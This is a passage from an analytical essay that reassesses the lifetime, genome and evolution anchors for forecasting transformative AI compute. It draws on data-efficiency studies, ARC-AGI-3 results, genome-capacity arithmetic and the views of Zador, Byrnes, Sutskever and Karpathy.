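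Developers can also use more compute on the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how well a model could perform with scarce data and unlimited compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually makes results worse, because the model starts to memorize. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevents this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helps further. With 200 million tokens, the full method needed about five times less data than the baseline, but that figure is extrapolated to unlimited compute, and no actual training run achieved the whole saving. The techniques date from when researchers had little data. According to the paper, their success suggests that easy gains remain. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) continues this kind of work by studying networks that apply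 the same layers repeatedly, which increases the computation on each word without adding parameters.

The BabyLM results provide little evidence about what a model could learn from as many words as a child encounters if it were trained with much more compute. The 100-million-word version of GPT-BERT from 2025 has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 1e18 FLOP, a millionth of the raw lifetime figure. If the brain's computing rate is anywhere near Cotra's estimate, a child has far more computation available for each word than GPT-BERT had. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model with both a lifetime's words and a lifetime's compute, the combination the lifetime anchor describes.

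### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra's second test is whether a model, after training, can learn an unfamiliar video game within a few hours. She allowed the model to train on other games first.

Some people thought that EfficientZero had already come close to human data efficiency, because it learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Cotra disagreed, because the system needed those hours to learn facts such as that the paddle moves left and right, and it then chose its moves by searching through possible futures. She said a person would understand what was going on in 15 to 60 seconds. One reader objected that this person would already have spent years watching things move and collide. That objection applies to EfficientZero, which started each game with no experience, but not to large language models, which are trained on far more text than any adult has encountered.

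The closest public test is now ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to use trial and error to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a top score of 0.37% at the benchmark's release, and a revision in April raised the top score to 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context. No verified result appears to be public for Claude Opus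 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models from Anthropic and Google.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, but the difference between the two scores is just as interesting for understanding how models learn. A model's parameters do not change while it plays, so it can learn about a game only from its context, the record of what it has seen and done. Managing that record better removed nearly all the remaining failures, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra could usually work out the rules but sometimes lost track of what it had found.

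On a literal reading, GPT-6 Astra has probably passed Cotra's second test. Training on other games does not disqualify it, because she allowed for that. But ARC-AGI-3's games are small, and she cared most about mastering skills that take a person a long time, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. A model that learns only within its context also starts from nothing in each new session unless someone has saved its notes. To build up a skill over months, it would need either a very good system of notes or further training, and models still need a great deal of data when they learn by training.

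The result is also weak evidence about how much compute it takes to teach fast learning. In Cotra's worked example, such training took 2e25 FLOP, which leading developers have been able to afford since 2023. Success in 2026 would contradict her estimate only if OpenAI had used far less compute to teach GPT-6 Astra this ability, and OpenAI has not published how much it used.

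## Why people learn from less data, and what follows for the lifetime anchor

People may need less data than models because their brains learn by a better method, because evolution gave them a head start, because their experience teaches them more per word, or because a very large network can learn from little data. All four explanations could be partly right, but they imply different amounts of training compute.

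- **A better method.** The brain's learning algorithm gets more out of each example, and researchers could find it or something as good. This supports the lifetime anchor: developers have enough compute and lack the method.
- **An evolved prior.** A prior is what a learner assumes before it has seen any data. If evolution supplied most of what makes people quick learners, the compute of one lifetime leaves out the search that produced the prior. The genome or evolution anchor is then the better guide.
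- **Better data.** Children see, touch and move things, adults teach them in a sensible order, and they investigate whatever puzzles them. This supports the lifetime anchor too, but with different training data.
- **A large network short of data.** The brain has at least 1e14 synapses and only one lifetime of experience, so it may be using compute to make up for missing data. In that case, low data use says little about total FLOP. It supports no anchor, but it removes one of Cotra's objections to the lifetime anchor.

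### What the genome can hold

The size of the human genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on through it. The genome has about 3e9 base pairs, and each is one of four letters, or two bits, so it can hold at most about 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compared the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Picking out one target among 1e11 neurons takes log₂(1e11), or about 37 bits, so a full list of 1e14 connections needs

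1e14 × 37 = 3.7e15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (SciTechDaily's article on later work from the same laboratory gives a ratio of 400,000.) The genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and it also has to encode the rest of the body.

Small animals do not face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table 2,000 times over, so a worm, unlike a person, can inherit its whole wiring diagram.

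The genome still has plenty of room for a learning algorithm. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, describes a program he wrote, about 8,000 lines long, that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. At 40 characters a line, that is a third of a megabyte, so the genome is more than 2,000 times larger. It could specify the brain's architecture, its learning rules, the timetable of its development and a long list of drives.

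The genome could even hold some learned content. GPT-BERT, the BabyLM winner that came close to human scores on English grammar, has about 120 million parameters, which at two bytes each would fill a third of the genome. The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, but it could hold a compact prior that makes learning much faster.

Evolution also had little time to prepare people for recent skills such as writing and algebra. Zador dates modern humans to a few hundred thousand years ago, roughly ten thousand generations, and writing is far younger than that.

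### How far a trained network can shrink

A compact prior is useful only if a short description can produce a capable network. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

The researchers used a small network as the "genome" for a large one. The small network takes labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They tested the rebuilt network before training it further.

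| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying small photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game *BeamRider* | About 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as trained | |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Nearly as good as trained | |

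An untrained network would score 10% on the digits and photographs. Much of what these networks had learned therefore fits into a far smaller description, but the human genome would require about 170 times more compression than the best achieved here.

On the photographs, the rebuilt network started well ahead of a network with random initial weights, but from any given score it improved no faster. The gap between people and models is mostly in how quickly they learn new things, so this result counts against the evolved prior as an explanation.

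A second test supports it. The researchers trained the network rebuilt from photographs to read house numbers. It needed about one pass through the data, whereas a random network needed about 20. Copying the original network in full worked equally well, so the compressed version had kept what was useful for the new task. The benefit disappeared on simpler tasks. A network rebuilt from handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. The researchers suspected that the network had learned only the specifics of digits, because both it and the tasks were too simple to require general features of images.

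One control experiment suggests that very little information may be enough to speed up learning. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connections of a rebuilt network, it scored no better than chance at first but then learned much faster than usual. Shuffling destroys the wiring and keeps only the overall spread of connection strengths, which a genome could specify in a few bytes.

The experiments don't show how much compute it takes to find a good prior. The researchers had to train the large network before they could compress it, and they adjusted the small network directly from the result. Natural selection cannot copy what an animal has learned back into its genes. A short description can also take a great deal of compute to find, just as a 20-character password is easy to store but hard to guess. The difficulty of this search is the best reason to keep some weight on the evolution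 anchor even though the genome is small.

### Innate ability and learning from scratch

Zador thinks animals' abilities come mostly from evolution rather than from learning during their lives. A spider hunts as soon as it is born, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel jumps between trees within months. He argues that no learning algorithm could explain abilities that appear with so little experience. Closely related species of deer mice also dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dug.

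Zador also argues that evolution prepares animals for what they do learn. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, though what the map contains depends on where they are. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth and later learn to recognize particular people. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas similarly prepare children to learn grammar and vocabulary.

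In a set of lecture slides, Zador concludes that "animal learning is no better than machine learning." On this view, training a neural network has to accomplish what both evolution and childhood learning do for a person, so comparing the network's data with a child's is unfair.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, holds nearly the opposite view about most of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the two parts in his theory a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

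The brain can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. Asterisk's essay describes a 2016 idea, which fits well with Byrnes's theory, that evolution may have built many specific cost functions, measures of error or success that train different parts of the cortex. A rule that makes an infant look at faces takes up very little of the genome but can shape an enormous number of synapses over the following years.

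Both men's positions are compatible with the arithmetic. They disagree about whether the genome's rules produce finished abilities or mainly specify what a general learner should learn. The animal evidence supports Zador on walking, hunting and digging. It is less relevant to reading, mathematics and programming, which no animal inherits and which matter most for transformative AI.

Some evidence also suggests that the cortex is general-purpose. Karpathy mentions experiments in which researchers rewired an animal's cortex between sight and hearing, and the animal still learned normally. Zador himself notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring. But Byrnes's 90% is a hypothesis about how much of the *brain* learns from scratch, and the other 10% could account for much more than a tenth of what makes people learn quickly.

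### Pretraining in place of evolution

If people do start with a valuable prior, developers may not need to repeat evolution to give a model one. Karpathy calls pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution built most of that ability in. He argues that nobody knows how to run evolution on a computer at that scale, but that imitating documents from the internet also produces a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and some intelligence.

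Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely accepted this, but answered that during pretraining a model also develops general circuits for tasks such as learning from examples in its prompt. He would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts, because he thinks models rely on memory too much.

If pretraining stands in for evolution, we should compare a person's childhood with what the model learns after pretraining, largely from its context. The gap of 30,000 times or more is then between the model's equivalent of evolution plus childhood and a person's childhood alone. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games fit this view, since it worked out most of the games within its context after a very long pretraining.

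Patel offered a calculation that may explain the difference. Llama 3 70B has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each token of its training text, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. The calculation shows that models handle new information very differently in training and in context, but the ratio is not a ratio of learning speeds, because storage is a poor measure of understanding.

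A person can also move things from one kind of memory to the other. Karpathy suspects the brain does this during sleep, and he said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent. This lack would help explain why models have trouble building a skill over months.

Karpathy's view weakens the argument that an evolved prior implies an enormous compute requirement. Human writing already contains much of what evolved brains have discovered, so a developer who trains on it gets part of evolution's result for 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP. Even a large inherited advantage therefore need not take anything like 1e41 FLOP to reproduce. This adds little support for the lifetime anchor, though, because training on human writing still takes far more than 1e24 FLOP.

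### The case for a better learning method

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, made the most direct argument for a better method in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He considers it obvious that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he asked whether evolution could explain the difference.

Sutskever uses the age of a skill to judge whether evolution explains why people learn it from little data. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could plausibly have given us an excellent prior for vision and movement. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on that prior. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have provided one, so if people also learn them quickly and reliably, Sutskever concludes that people probably have better machine learning, "period".

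A good objection to Sutskever's argument is that people invented mathematics and programming languages, and kept the notations and concepts that human minds could manage. These subjects may therefore draw on much older abilities, such as language, planning and a sense of space, and a prior for those would also help with algebra. The age of a skill is still evidence, but it distinguishes the two explanations less clearly than he suggests.

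He also described one possible part of a better method, a value function. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback on how well it did. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, as a chess player knows that losing a piece is bad long before the game ends. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function and that emotions, which evolution hardwired, are part of it. That would be a small inherited component with large effects, much like Byrnes's steering subsystem. But he said a value function only speeds up what a model could learn without one, so he does not regard it as the whole answer.

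Readers cannot check his main idea, because he said he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them publicly. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, having raised $3 billion for a company that is betting on new methods. Since he spoke, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games has risen from under 1% to at least 62.7%, which weakens his claim about learning within a context. The improvement is much weaker evidence about how well models learn through training, where they still use vastly more data than people.

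His best evidence that researchers could find such a method is that past major improvements in method did not require the largest computers. Researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, and none of the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, which took much more compute than discovering it.

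### Whether children have better data

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, attributes much of the gap to what people learn from and in what order. He estimates that a person takes in about 1e15 bits through the senses over a lifetime, mostly of low value, plus about 1e10 bits of language that parents, schools and authors have selected and sorted over many generations. A model gets its text in random order, and much of that text is junk.

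If the 1e15 bits count as training data, people are not especially efficient learners, and there is little left to explain. Cannell answers that everyday experience of objects and movement probably helps with abstract subjects, but is unlikely to be the only source of human efficiency. Blind children learn language without difficulty, which limits how much can depend on sight.

Sutskever's childhood gives another reason for doubt. At five he was keen on cars and, he believes, could already recognize them well enough to drive. A five-year-old spends most of the day in the same few rooms, so the visual data may be plentiful but not varied. If he could see that well after such monotonous data, that suggests an evolved prior or a better learning method.

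Sorting the text has not helped models much either, since the BabyLM entrants who arranged it from simple to complex gained less than those who changed the model. Choosing what to learn and being taught are harder to dismiss. A child can ask about the one thing that confuses her, and an adult can see what she got wrong and explain it differently, but a model trained on a fixed collection of text gets neither kind of help. Patel made a related point that researchers learn from a mentor's conversation and example without anyone having to design a score for each step.

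Better data probably explains part of the gap, but it has the least support of the four as the main explanation. It should add little weight to the lifetime anchor until someone trains an ordinary model on experience the model selects itself and finds that it needs much less data.

### A large brain with little data

The gap between people and language models is much smaller in compute than in words. By age 20, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s has performed about 6e23 FLOP. Meta used 60 times as much, 3.8e25 FLOP, to train Llama 3.1-405B, but trained it on at least 30,000 times as many words. The brain therefore uses around 500 times as much compute per word as the model did in training. Most of that goes to seeing, moving and other functions, but even if language gets only a tenth, the ratio is still 50.

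An animal cannot easily get more data in its short life, but larger networks learn more from each example, so it makes sense for an animal to have a big brain.

Size alone cannot explain the gap, though, at least with present methods. In their study of compute-optimal training, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer splits the compute in the best way, the term for size is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow 1.82-fold without changing the total error, and *D* could fall by a factor of

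1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

According to this formula, a model of unlimited size would need about an eighth of the data. The experiments on training with unlimited compute found a similar saving, about fivefold. The gap between models and people is at least 30,000-fold, so size accounts for roughly one of the four and a half orders of magnitude. If the brain gets much more than that from being large, it must be using its size in a way that current networks do not, and the explanation would again be a better method.

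The comparison of compute still matters for the lifetime anchor, because the anchor is a claim about FLOP. Cotra gave the anchor a low weight partly because models need so many examples, but in FLOP the largest models are within a few orders of magnitude of a person. Sutskever said that neurons may do more computation than people think, but the largest known runs have passed even the top of Carlsmith's usual range for a lifetime.

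Cannell drew a stronger conclusion from the same comparison. He argued that GPT-4 had used roughly a lifetime's compute and was already an early form of general intelligence, with broader knowledge than any person but less ability than an expert to complete a task. He thought developers probably had enough compute by then and needed better software.

GPT-4's training compute of 2.1e25 FLOP is about 20 human lifetimes by Cotra's figure, and anything from a fifth of a lifetime to 2,000 lifetimes across Carlsmith's range. GPT-4 learned dozens of languages and the basics of nearly every profession, which no person does. If a developer could trade that breadth for depth, using the same compute to learn one profession as thoroughly as a person does, a lifetime's worth might be enough. No one has shown how to do this. Training a model only on medical text, for example, does not give it a doctor's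 judgement.

### The lifetime anchor after 1e24 FLOP

The lifetime anchor can mean two things, and training runs have tested only the claim that about 1e24 FLOP is enough to train a model that transforms the economy with current methods. That claim is false, because developers have trained dozens of models with more compute since 2022 and none has transformed the economy.

The other claim is that *some* method could produce a transformative model with about that much compute. Failed runs with existing methods cannot refute it. If the estimate of the brain's computing rate is about right, every skilled adult is an example of such a method working, though it starts from a genome. A program that learned as well as a person could be copied many times, and that would probably be transformative. Nobody knows whether researchers can find such a method or how long it would take.

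The case for lowering the weight rests on how long researchers have been able to search for a suitable method. At Grok 4's price of about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1e24 FLOP costs around $1 million. Thousands of organizations can afford that, and the leading companies spend billions a year on experiments. If such a method exists and researchers have a 30% chance of finding it each year, the probability of four years without success is 24%. With a 10% chance each year, it is 66%. The lack of success so far is therefore good evidence against a method that is easy to find, but weak evidence against one that is hard to find. If part of the human advantage is an evolved prior, the search may also take much longer than four years of failure would suggest.

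On the other hand, the genome is far too small to contain an adult's knowledge, so people must learn nearly all of it within one lifetime. Current models already learn quickly within their context. As compute gets cheaper, developers can also try many more methods. The $3 billion that Sutskever's company has raised would pay for about 3,000 runs of 1e24 FLOP if it all went on training. Most large developers have put their effort into one family of methods, so their failures are little evidence against the others.

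In the calculation for a failed run, these considerations affect only the chance that a run with enough compute fails because of its method.

| Chance that a run with enough compute fails for lack of the right method | Lifetime anchor's weight, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% |

A chance of around 75% seems reasonable, because developers have tried many variations but few fundamentally different ways of learning. On that basis, the anchor should keep a weight of about 4%, slightly less than Cotra's 5%. A forecaster persuaded by Zador should go lower, since the missing piece would then be the product of a very long search. One convinced by Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming could reasonably keep the 5% or go somewhat higher.

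The 4% depends on a looser definition than Cotra's. Her anchors describe what 2020 methods could achieve with a few years of further work, so a completely new way of learning would count as algorithmic progress, and the lifetime anchor would keep only 1.6%. The looser definition is more useful for a forecast because it allows for a sudden improvement far beyond the hundredfold limit she set for the lower-compute anchors. But a forecaster who uses it would count the same breakthrough twice by also adding it to the rate of algorithmic progress.

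This also changes what the lifetime anchor predicts. If that anchor is right, developers can already afford the training run, and the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody has the right idea. The other anchors predict that transformative AI becomes more likely each year as developers can afford larger runs.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to train a model on about 100 million words with up to 1e24 FLOP, then test how well it learns a wide range of unfamiliar skills. Researchers could use an ordinary model as the baseline, then change one thing at a time.

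| Change to the baseline | If the model then learns as well as a person | Effect on the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| A new learning algorithm, starting from random connections | The brain probably has a better method | Lifetime rises sharply |
| An ordinary algorithm, starting from a compressed prior of at most 750 megabytes | A prior the size of the genome is enough | Genome or evolution rises, depending on what the prior cost to find |
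| An ordinary algorithm that chooses its own experience and has a teacher | Children have better data | Lifetime rises |
| An ordinary algorithm with a much larger network | The brain makes up for missing data with compute | The compute used gives a direct estimate of the requirement |

The compressed prior needs the most care, because researchers would probably extract it from a large model trained on internet text, and 750 megabytes can hold many facts. The tests would therefore have to use invented languages, games and branches of mathematics that appear in no training text. Using a large model as the teacher raises the same problem, because any hint could pass on something the model learned from trillions of words.

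A single new algorithm that worked from random connections would settle the matter in favor of the lifetime anchor. Even a hundred failures might only mean that the right algorithm hadn't been found yet. But if a compressed prior succeeded where every random start had failed, that would be strong evidence that people begin life with something valuable, and the main uncertainty would be how much compute was needed to find it.

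## The genome and evolution anchors

If people inherit something valuable at birth, someone who wants to build its equivalent has to search for it. That search takes 1e41 FLOP under the evolution anchor and 3e33 under the genome anchor. Cotra gave each anchor a weight of 10%. The abilities models have learned since 2020 are a reason to lower the evolution anchor's weight to about 3% and the genome anchor's to about 5%.

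### Counting evolution's computation

Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably date from when animals split from other complex life. That was about 6e8 years ago, which she rounded to 1e16 seconds.
- **Population.** Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive today. She took 1e21 as the average number of creatures alive at any time.
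- **Computing rate.** The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm computes at about 1e4 FLOP/s.

Together these give

1e21 × 1e4 × 1e16 = 1e41 FLOP.

Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Together they compute at 1e25 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 7e24 FLOP/s of seven billion human brains, and humans didn't exist for nearly all of the period. Cotra said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

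An older count lands in the same region. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, started from about 1e19 insects with the brains of fruit flies and added a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 1e25 neurons. A computer might need anything from 1 to 1e10 FLOP/s to simulate one neuron, depending on the detail. At 1 FLOP/s each, a billion years of neurons come to 3e41 FLOP. (The paper states its result as the speed of a computer that finishes the job in a year, 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The inputs it lists give 1e34 at the low end.)

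### A blind search as an upper bound

The evolution anchor gives the right compute requirement if researchers can do little better than simulate natural selection, starting from a random network of a few dozen neurons. Epoch AI describes evolution on this view as a huge search over brain designs and environments that eventually found the human brain by chance.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Cotra noted that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever animal may die in a flood before it breeds. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that much selection went into traits such as immunity to parasites rather than intelligence, and that the same lethal mutations keep recurring. They thought a better search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders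 of magnitude and saw no basis for choosing among these figures.

Cotra nevertheless left the median at 1e41. She might have missed relevant computation, such as the activity of cells that came before true neurons. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor's 1e38, even though the evolution anchor represents a less efficient search. Instead, she gave the distribution a long tail toward lower compute.

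The figure therefore works better as a soft upper bound than as a prediction. Karnofsky defended her whole method similarly in his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper bound is useful only if the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it, so the criticisms that would raise the total matter most.

### Energy, environment and luck

The table lists criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, and the change each criticism would make.

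| Criticism | Direction | Resulting total or weight |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's energy, near the physical limit of computing | Up | 1e45 FLOP |
| Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body | Down | Ceiling of 2e40, best guess 2e37 |
| Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human brain | Down | Ceiling of 6e40, best guess 9e37 |
| Simulating a coarse environment | Up by 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP or more | Still 1e41 |
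| Simulating every molecule | Up | 1e60 |
| Observers see only successes | Up by 0 to 6 orders of magnitude | 1e41 to 1e47 |
| Evolution searches inefficiently | Down | Weight of 3% instead of 10% |

**Energy.** The forecaster Ege Erdil treated Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which limits how much computation that budget could support. After rough deductions for inefficiency and energy that life never uses, he estimated 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the rate at which people turn energy into computation, counting either all the food a person eats or only the brain's share. They argued that people must get more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight yields, so this rate should give an upper limit.

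The two ceilings are less secure than they look. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP/s it performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the 4e33 joules of sunlight Earth receives in a billion years would power 2e47 FLOP, about three million times the published ceiling of 6e40. The inputs are in a separate spreadsheet, and the text does not explain the difference. A reduction of that size is plausible, because plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight, animals eat part of what the plants store, and nervous systems use a small part of what the animals eat. But the ceiling would then rest on a guess about how much of the sunlight's energy reaches nervous systems, and physics alone does not rule out 1e41 FLOP.

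**Environment.** Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, objected that neurons need something to respond to, so anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate a world as well as the brains in it. The world could take far more compute than the brains, or almost none by comparison. Simulating the brains takes 1e25 FLOP/s. A computer that ran a model of Earth's atmosphere had a peak speed of 4e13 FLOP/s, and the video game *Minecraft* needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s. But a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated that simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom would take a total of 1e60 FLOP.

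The evolution anchor's total compute depends heavily on how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. If simulating the world took as much compute as simulating the brains, the total would only double, and the world's share would be 2e10 FLOP/s for each square meter of Earth's surface. That seems ample for terrain and weather, but it is only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm if divided among 1e21 worms. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest sufficient world and gave up.

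Shulman and Bostrom expected that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. Language models lend this view some support because they train mostly on text, which takes almost no compute to supply, though people who lived in the real world had to write it.

Every civilization that asks how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. Earth's history might therefore show how much compute an extraordinarily lucky run used, in which case a second run with the same compute would almost certainly fail.

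How much we should worry about this depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells us to reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence provides no evidence about the difficulty.
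- The *self-indication assumption* also tells us to favor theories on which more observers exist. It implies very strongly that intelligence evolves easily, and hardly any evidence could outweigh it. Some people see that as a reason to reject the principle.

Even under the self-sampling assumption, Earth's history contains useful evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use, and crows did so separately. Observers could have existed even if these abilities had never evolved outside their own line of descent, so the fact that they did suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extremely hard. We still don't know from this evidence how hard it was to evolve the first neurons, or to get from crow-level intelligence to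 human intelligence.

The timing of human evolution also suggests a limit on how many hard steps it involved. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*, so with many hard steps most successes should come near the end of the period. People appeared when about 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that completed them would have done so this early. Dozens of hard steps are very unlikely, and there was probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

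The same formula helps explain why the correction is modest. Erdil based his correction on a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which about one planet in 1e20 produces an expanding civilization, after about six hard steps. Simulating 1e20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the estimate. But if the chance of success grows as *t*^6, running one simulation about 2,000 times longer raises the chance by the same factor and adds only a little over three orders of magnitude. Erdil put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, and argued that it could be zero if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years.

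Unlike our own existence, the success of language models is evidence about the difficulty of intelligence without this bias, because people would still have been here to see the models fail. It makes extreme luck less likely, at least for the abilities the models have.

### Why gradient descent searches better

The strongest reason to expect a requirement below 1e41 is that gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, gets more information from each trial than natural selection does. A mutation produces one noisy result, which is whether the animal leaves more descendants. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. For an ordinary network, this takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

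To get the same information by trial and error, a developer would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network after each change. For GPT-3, that would take 175 billion runs per training step. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient descent, because a search can make progress without knowing the effect of every parameter. Gradient descent also needs a smooth measure of error, and it does not choose the network's architecture. People choose the architecture, but unlike natural selection, they can reason about why a design failed.

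According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn considered evolutionary search so inefficient that he would reduce the evolution anchor's weight to 3%. Cotra knew in 2020 that gradient descent was more efficient than evolutionary search, and partly allowed for this in the long tail. Since then, developers have applied gradient descent at a much larger scale, and we can see what it produces.

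### How far progress counts against the anchor

The largest training run with a public estimate used 5e26 FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Cotra estimates that animals performed that much computation every 50 seconds. Matching the run with 2020 algorithms would take 1.2e29 FLOP, equal to a little over three hours of evolution. Yet models trained at this scale write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems, which no animal except humans can do.

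Some of this success depends on past evolution, because the models learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. But Cotra's weights concern the least compute a developer would need in the actual world, where that text already exists.

A better objection starts from the order in which abilities evolved. Fewer than 1e7 people were alive at any time before farming. Even if that many brains had run at 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole six million years since the split from chimpanzees, they would have performed only 2e36 FLOP, about a fifty-thousandth of the anchor's 1e41. Human language and abstract reasoning evolved in that period. Nearly all of the anchor's computation came earlier, when animals were acquiring senses, movement and basic learning. Models have therefore matched some of the abilities that took evolution the least computation, and we might expect the ones that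 took the most to take models much longer.

This is close to Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could equal adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could equal a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. In Erdil's version, the abilities that evolution refined longest, such as movement and perception, may be the ones that take the most compute to reproduce. Success at mathematics and code is then weak evidence about the total. (Moravec himself was an optimist. Shulman and Bostrom quote him comparing AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.)

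Robotics is the natural test, and the results are mixed. Learning to walk has turned out to take little compute. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation on one graphics processor. It learned to cross uneven ground in 20 minutes and then worked on a real robot. Even if the processor ran at a generous 1e14 FLOP/s, the training used about 1e17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of what animals performed in one second. Driving took far more effort, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

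Robots' manual skills still lag behind AI models' abstract reasoning, as Moravec's paradox predicts. In 2020 Cotra listed tying knots, gluing and folding among the jobs that older robots did badly, because each object differs slightly from the last. No robot yet appears to do such work as reliably as a person in whatever home or workshop it enters, while the best models have gone from simple text completion to advanced mathematics.

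The difficulty of training robots to use their hands is more likely due to a shortage of data than to a need for anything like 1e41 FLOP. Developers can download trillions of words, but nobody has recorded what people's fingers felt as they worked. If older abilities took more compute to train, walking should have been harder than using hands, because animals walked long before any had hands. Some old abilities may still take a lot of compute, since a walking controller falls well short of an animal, which can also find food, avoid predators and adapt to an injured leg.

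How much this matters depends on how a model transforms the world. It would not need hands to speed up AI research, but to run laboratories, farms and building sites it would need either hands or people to do the physical work.
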